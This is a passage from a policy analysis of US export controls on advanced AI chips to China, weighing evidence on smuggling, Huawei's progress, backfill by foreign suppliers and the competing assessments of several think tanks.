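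Public records capture far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years. C4ADS says these totals are almost certainly too low. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, so they are the kind of customer the controls are meant to stop, although 56 chips are too few to train a leading model.

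Chorzempa and his co-authors feared that tighter controls would encourage smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, and that their combined computing power tripled. It attributes part of the rise to the April 2025 ban on H20 sales. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in the three months after the ban. But the most sought-after chip in that period was the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is far more powerful than the H20. Many buyers would probably have wanted it even if they could still have bought the H20 legally.

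Smuggling is also an odd item to list as a cost, because without the controls the same chips would have gone to China legally. It mostly reduces the benefit of a control and adds no new harm apart from the expense of enforcement and the loss of information about who has the chips. Epoch AI's estimate, even at the low end, is strong evidence against the claim that the controls deny China advanced chips, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they slow China down. The median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies that China had only around a tenth of the total with those chips included.

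### Huawei, SMIC and the missing comparison

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures advanced chips for it. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian account of a report in The Register. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and a smaller Chinese designer, Cambricon, were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. But Washington and Beijing have both made it hard for Nvidia to enter the Chinese market, so Huawei could have come to lead it with the same chips it would have made without those restrictions.

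Total output is a better comparison. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Its chips are weaker, and it makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls constrain the most important ways it could expand. Manufacturing is one constraint, because SMIC has had no access to EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government cancelled an export licence for them under American pressure.

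SMIC has still advanced further than the controls were meant to allow. It developed a 7-nanometre chip with Huawei at a speed CSIS calls impressive, although the chip could be made with machines the controls did not cover. Huawei had previously bought chips of that standard from the American company Qualcomm, so restricting an American supplier clearly moved business to a Chinese one.

The New York Fed study suggests this was a common pattern. Compared with other Chinese firms, those on the BIS lists ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This is good evidence that listings bring Chinese suppliers new customers, but not that the replacements were as good or that the suppliers innovated faster as a result. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes another study that links controls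 on dual-use goods between 2007 and 2019 to more high-quality innovation by Chinese technology manufacturers. That period ended before the October 7 controls, which also restricted the equipment a Chinese chipmaker would need to respond in the same way.

Judging whether the controls accelerated Chinese innovation requires knowing how fast it would have gone without them. China was trying to replace foreign chip technology long before 2018, when a US ban on sales to the telecommunications company ZTE began the current era of controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set targets with deadlines, including Chinese-made EUV machines before 2030. The equipment maker AMEC received money from China's state semiconductor fund in 2015, and its competitor Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, as CSIS recounts. A researcher who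 only compared Chinese firms before and after October 2022 would credit the controls with growth that came from these earlier subsidies.

Evidence from other industries is also inconclusive. China came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them without any US controls on that equipment, so a ban is not needed to explain rapid progress. Research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese makers of chip equipment grew very fast both before and after the controls began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS offers two explanations for the slowdown. The 2022 controls may have cut these companies off from foreign parts and expertise, or their customers may have spent the money on stockpiling foreign machines. The figures also exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish their research spending.

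Chinese leaders treated the ban on ZTE as a turning point, and in 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, but it feared future ones, and BIS listed it in December 2022. A study that measured the effect of the controls on YMTC only from its listing would treat the previous three years of that work as something the company would have done anyway.

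## How his work was used and how other analysts judge the controls

In August 2022, Emily Weinstein (2022), then a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited a chart by Chorzempa in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body. She was testifying about the export controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not the chip controls on China. The chart, published that June, showed that exports to Russia had fallen significantly, both from countries that had joined the sanctions and from countries that had not.

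Weinstein also cited a Commerce Department figure showing that the value of American exports of the newly controlled goods had fallen 95.9 percent from a year earlier. That proves only that American companies complied. The controls could still have failed if companies in other countries had replaced the lost sales, which is known as backfill, and Chorzempa's chart was evidence that they had not yet done so.

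China mattered most to the sanctions on Russia because it was the country best placed to replace Western suppliers. According to Asia Financial, Chorzempa found that Chinese exports to Russia were 38 percent lower than in the second half of 2021, and that exports from other countries outside the sanctions coalition had fallen by a similar amount. In his view, one of the sanctions' crucial successes was that countries sympathetic to Russia had found it difficult and unwise to rescue its economy.

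Chinese companies had reasons to be careful. Under the foreign direct product rule, they could violate the US controls without buying anything directly from the United States, and American officials threatened violators with consequences. Weinstein judged from public information that Beijing was mostly taking care to comply.

The fall did not last. Two weeks after she testified, Klein (2022) reported in *The Squeeze on Russia Is Loosening* that exports to Russia from the major manufacturing economies had been rising rapidly since April. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of how neutral countries responded, found that countries in the coalition cut their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia by 80 percent, while countries outside it raised theirs by 40 percent. As a result, Russia's total imports of sanctioned goods did not fall much relative to its other imports. In February 2025 Ribakova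 (2025) told the same commission that without China's help in evading sanctions, Russia would have had neither the money for the war nor the technology it needed on the battlefield.

Some of the early decline probably had little to do with export controls. Neutral countries' exports of unsanctioned goods to Russia also fell by 20 percent, which looks more like the result of payment and shipping problems or weak Russian demand. CEPII, a French economics institute, likewise suggests that other measures, including financial sanctions, help explain why Russia's total trade stayed below its pre-war level.

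Chorzempa's finding therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a broad coalition can disrupt a country's imports for some months, even imports from countries outside the coalition. Weinstein concluded that controls work better when allies take part and the purpose is clear. But she expected "vastly different results" from a similar effort against China, which is more self-sufficient than Russia and central to many other countries' supply chains. She also doubted that anything short of an invasion of Taiwan would produce such a coalition.

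The effects of the chip controls partly support her view. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) compared the dates of unilateral US measures with monthly trade data in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, which summarises the results, reports that American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. The rise is consistent with backfill, but some of it may come from American toolmakers' own plants in Singapore, and some from Chinese stockpiling.

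### Citations of the two briefs

RePEc, an index of economics research, lists one work citing Chorzempa's brief on Korea and one citing his brief with colleagues on sanctions lists. It counts only citations from works it indexes, so it would miss testimony such as Weinstein's.

In *China's Slowdown* (2024), the economist Barry Eichengreen asks why Chinese growth has fallen and treats US export controls as one of the lesser causes. He uses Chorzempa's brief to show how the controls affect South Korea. By the time the article appeared in February 2024, BIS had exempted Korean plants in China from most of the equipment rules. Eichengreen mentions the exemption but still repeats Chorzempa's forecast, made before it was granted, that the plants would decline.

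The second is *Between sanctions and subsidies*, a Bank of Italy paper from April 2025. Patrignani, Savini Zangrandi and Schiavone (2025) list the sanctions brief in their references. They estimate that the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan will put more than $400 billion of public money into the chip industry over five to ten years. They conclude that this spending, together with export controls, will reduce these economies' dependence on foreign suppliers but not end it, and that heavy-handed intervention could damage the industry.

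These citations show that other researchers found the briefs useful. They are not evidence that either brief changed a government's policy.

### Leaks and delay

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, holds that the controls work. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) uses a modest standard, counting the controls as a success if they delay China's AI development and make it more expensive.

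The argument rests on the fact that training a large model takes thousands of matching chips running together for weeks. Smugglers deliver small, irregular batches at high prices and without warranties, so developers who rely on them struggle to build a large system or repeat a training run. Developers who use Chinese chips instead need more chips and more electricity to get the same result. FDD adds that Chinese technology founders have named the controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as the main constraint on their work. These statements are useful evidence, although founders whose companies are behind have an obvious reason to blame Washington.

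The point about small batches is hard to reconcile with the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege diversion on a far larger scale. FDD also argues that the persistence of a black market proves the controls "bite". The high prices support this claim, because buyers would not pay them if they could get enough chips legally, but the volume of smuggling does not, since each smuggled chip makes computing power less scarce.

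The hardware gap is better evidence for FDD's side. In June 2026 Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Feith attributed much of the gap to US and allied controls.

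Chorzempa agrees with FDD that the controls can hold Chinese companies back, as his comments on memory chips and rented computing power show. They disagree about the effect on Chinese innovation, which Chorzempa and colleagues warn could speed up because of sanctions and controls. FDD replies that China's push to develop its chip industry began before the controls, but that push could still have sped up after 2022.

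### The harm to American chipmakers

In spring 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) reached nearly the opposite verdict, judging the AI chip controls "largely" a failure in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. ITIF supports keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military but objects to cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market.

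ITIF's main argument is that the American market alone is too small to cover the high cost of developing each generation of chips. When Washington blocks a sale to China, the American company loses money it could have spent on research, and a Chinese competitor may gain a customer. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction on the H20.

FDD answers that a company worth about $4 trillion, as Nvidia was in September 2025, is hardly suffering. That valuation makes it hard to believe that Nvidia lacked money for research, though it could still have lost sales in China, because the valuation reflects enormous demand elsewhere. ITIF's argument is probably stronger for smaller suppliers without that demand, such as those that lost revenue and cut jobs after the US listed their Chinese customers.

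ITIF also pointed to Huawei's progress with the Ascend 910C, which analysts expected to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. If Feith is right that a later Huawei chip still fell short of the H100 in 2026, those analysts were much too optimistic. But ITIF's case does not depend on China matching Nvidia. ITIF says China wants products good enough to replace imports, and a protected home market gives Huawei buyers for weaker chips.

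More recent evidence of backfill comes from a survey published in August 2026 by the US-China Business Council, whose members are American companies that do business in China. According to Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, 82 percent of firms with delayed export licences said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. These firms have an interest in saying so because they want their licences approved. The survey also covers industrial goods, where substitutes may be easier to find than for a leading AI chip.

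In their 2024 brief, Chorzempa and his co-authors share ITIF's worries about innovation, but they treat the harms as possible and weigh them against the benefits of isolating Chinese firms. They do not conclude that the controls have failed. ITIF contradicts Chorzempa on memory chips, citing YMTC as an example of Chinese progress despite the restrictions. YMTC's growth since then supports ITIF's view.

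### Agreement on chipmaking equipment

ITIF makes an exception for chipmaking equipment, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It credits the Biden administration with persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced machines, especially those for EUV lithography, and wants the policy to continue.

Advocates of strict controls agree. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that equipment controls are the most decisive leverage the United States has in its technology competition with China, and he wants to tighten them.

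Chorzempa's Korean brief is most relevant here because it describes how equipment controls affect an ally. An analyst can oppose limits on Nvidia's sales and still favour the equipment controls that threaten Samsung's plant in Xi'an. ITIF acknowledges that these controls impose costs on American and allied toolmakers, and it recommends expanding trade with friendly countries to compensate. That would help toolmakers much more than a Korean company that has already built a factory in China and needs their machines to keep it competitive.

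Exempting the Korean plants would reduce the harm, and BIS exempted them for two years. The argument against an exemption is that it lets advanced production continue in China. Chorzempa's brief estimates the harm from not exempting the plants but does not settle how much security the United States would give up by exempting them.

### Whether a delay can last

In September 2026, CSIS published an assessment of the controls that falls between FDD's and ITIF's. Wessner argues that controls can only delay China, so he recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. In his view, a delay is worthwhile if the United States uses the time to move further ahead.

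CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* describes an earlier example of the limits of controls. In the early 2000s, the United States tried to stop China from buying high-performance processors, and Commerce officials talked of keeping the country "two generations behind". Manufacturers make so many chips that sales are hard to restrict, and buyers could use older chips in place of newer ones. According to the paper, one result was that China tried harder to build its own industry.

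The comparison with AI chips is imperfect. A developer can replace a modern AI chip with several older ones, but training a large model takes so much computing power that the extra chips and electricity become a serious expense. A delay is therefore more plausible now than it was then, but a permanent lead is not.

Chorzempa's forecast for Korea partly resembles Wessner's view in that he expected the controls to bring an early benefit and then growing costs. But he was writing about how Korean firms would fare, and neither brief's abstract contains an estimate of how long the controls will delay China or a recommendation for what the United States should do with that time.

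### Bargaining with the controls

Rhodium Group compared two policies in December 2026. Under the transactional policy, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives US computing capacity as a multiple of the capacity that would be available to Chinese firms.

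| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The strict policy gives the United States a larger lead in every column. But if opponents of strict controls are right that strictness speeds up Chinese production, while bargaining keeps its growth slow, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. On these figures, China's reaction could cancel the advantage of strict controls by 2030, but would reverse it only if Chinese production grew even faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case.

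The earlier date matters more if recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, soon gives the leader a decisive advantage. People who expect this care most about the twelvefold lead in 2027. If the effects arrive gradually, there is more reason to worry about 2030 and after, and about the sales American firms give up in the meantime.

Supporters of bargaining also hope that Chinese firms will come to depend on American chips, which would give Washington leverage. FDD doubts that Beijing would allow this. Even after the United States approved H20 sales in August 2025, Chinese state guidance and media warned against relying on American chips. China later obstructed H200 imports, which fits FDD's view. Before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, two analysts warned that once the controls are open to negotiation, the United States may give up a long-term advantage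 for a short-term diplomatic gain, according to FDD Action (2026).

According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments used to adjust export controls when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and did not treat them as bargaining chips.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled compromise between the two policies it outlines, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. It expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance regardless.

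Neither of Chorzempa's abstracts addresses whether Washington should trade controls for concessions. If Washington does, the 2024 brief's complaint about secrecy becomes more serious, because outsiders cannot tell whether BIS lacks evidence against an unlisted company or is holding the listing back for a negotiation.
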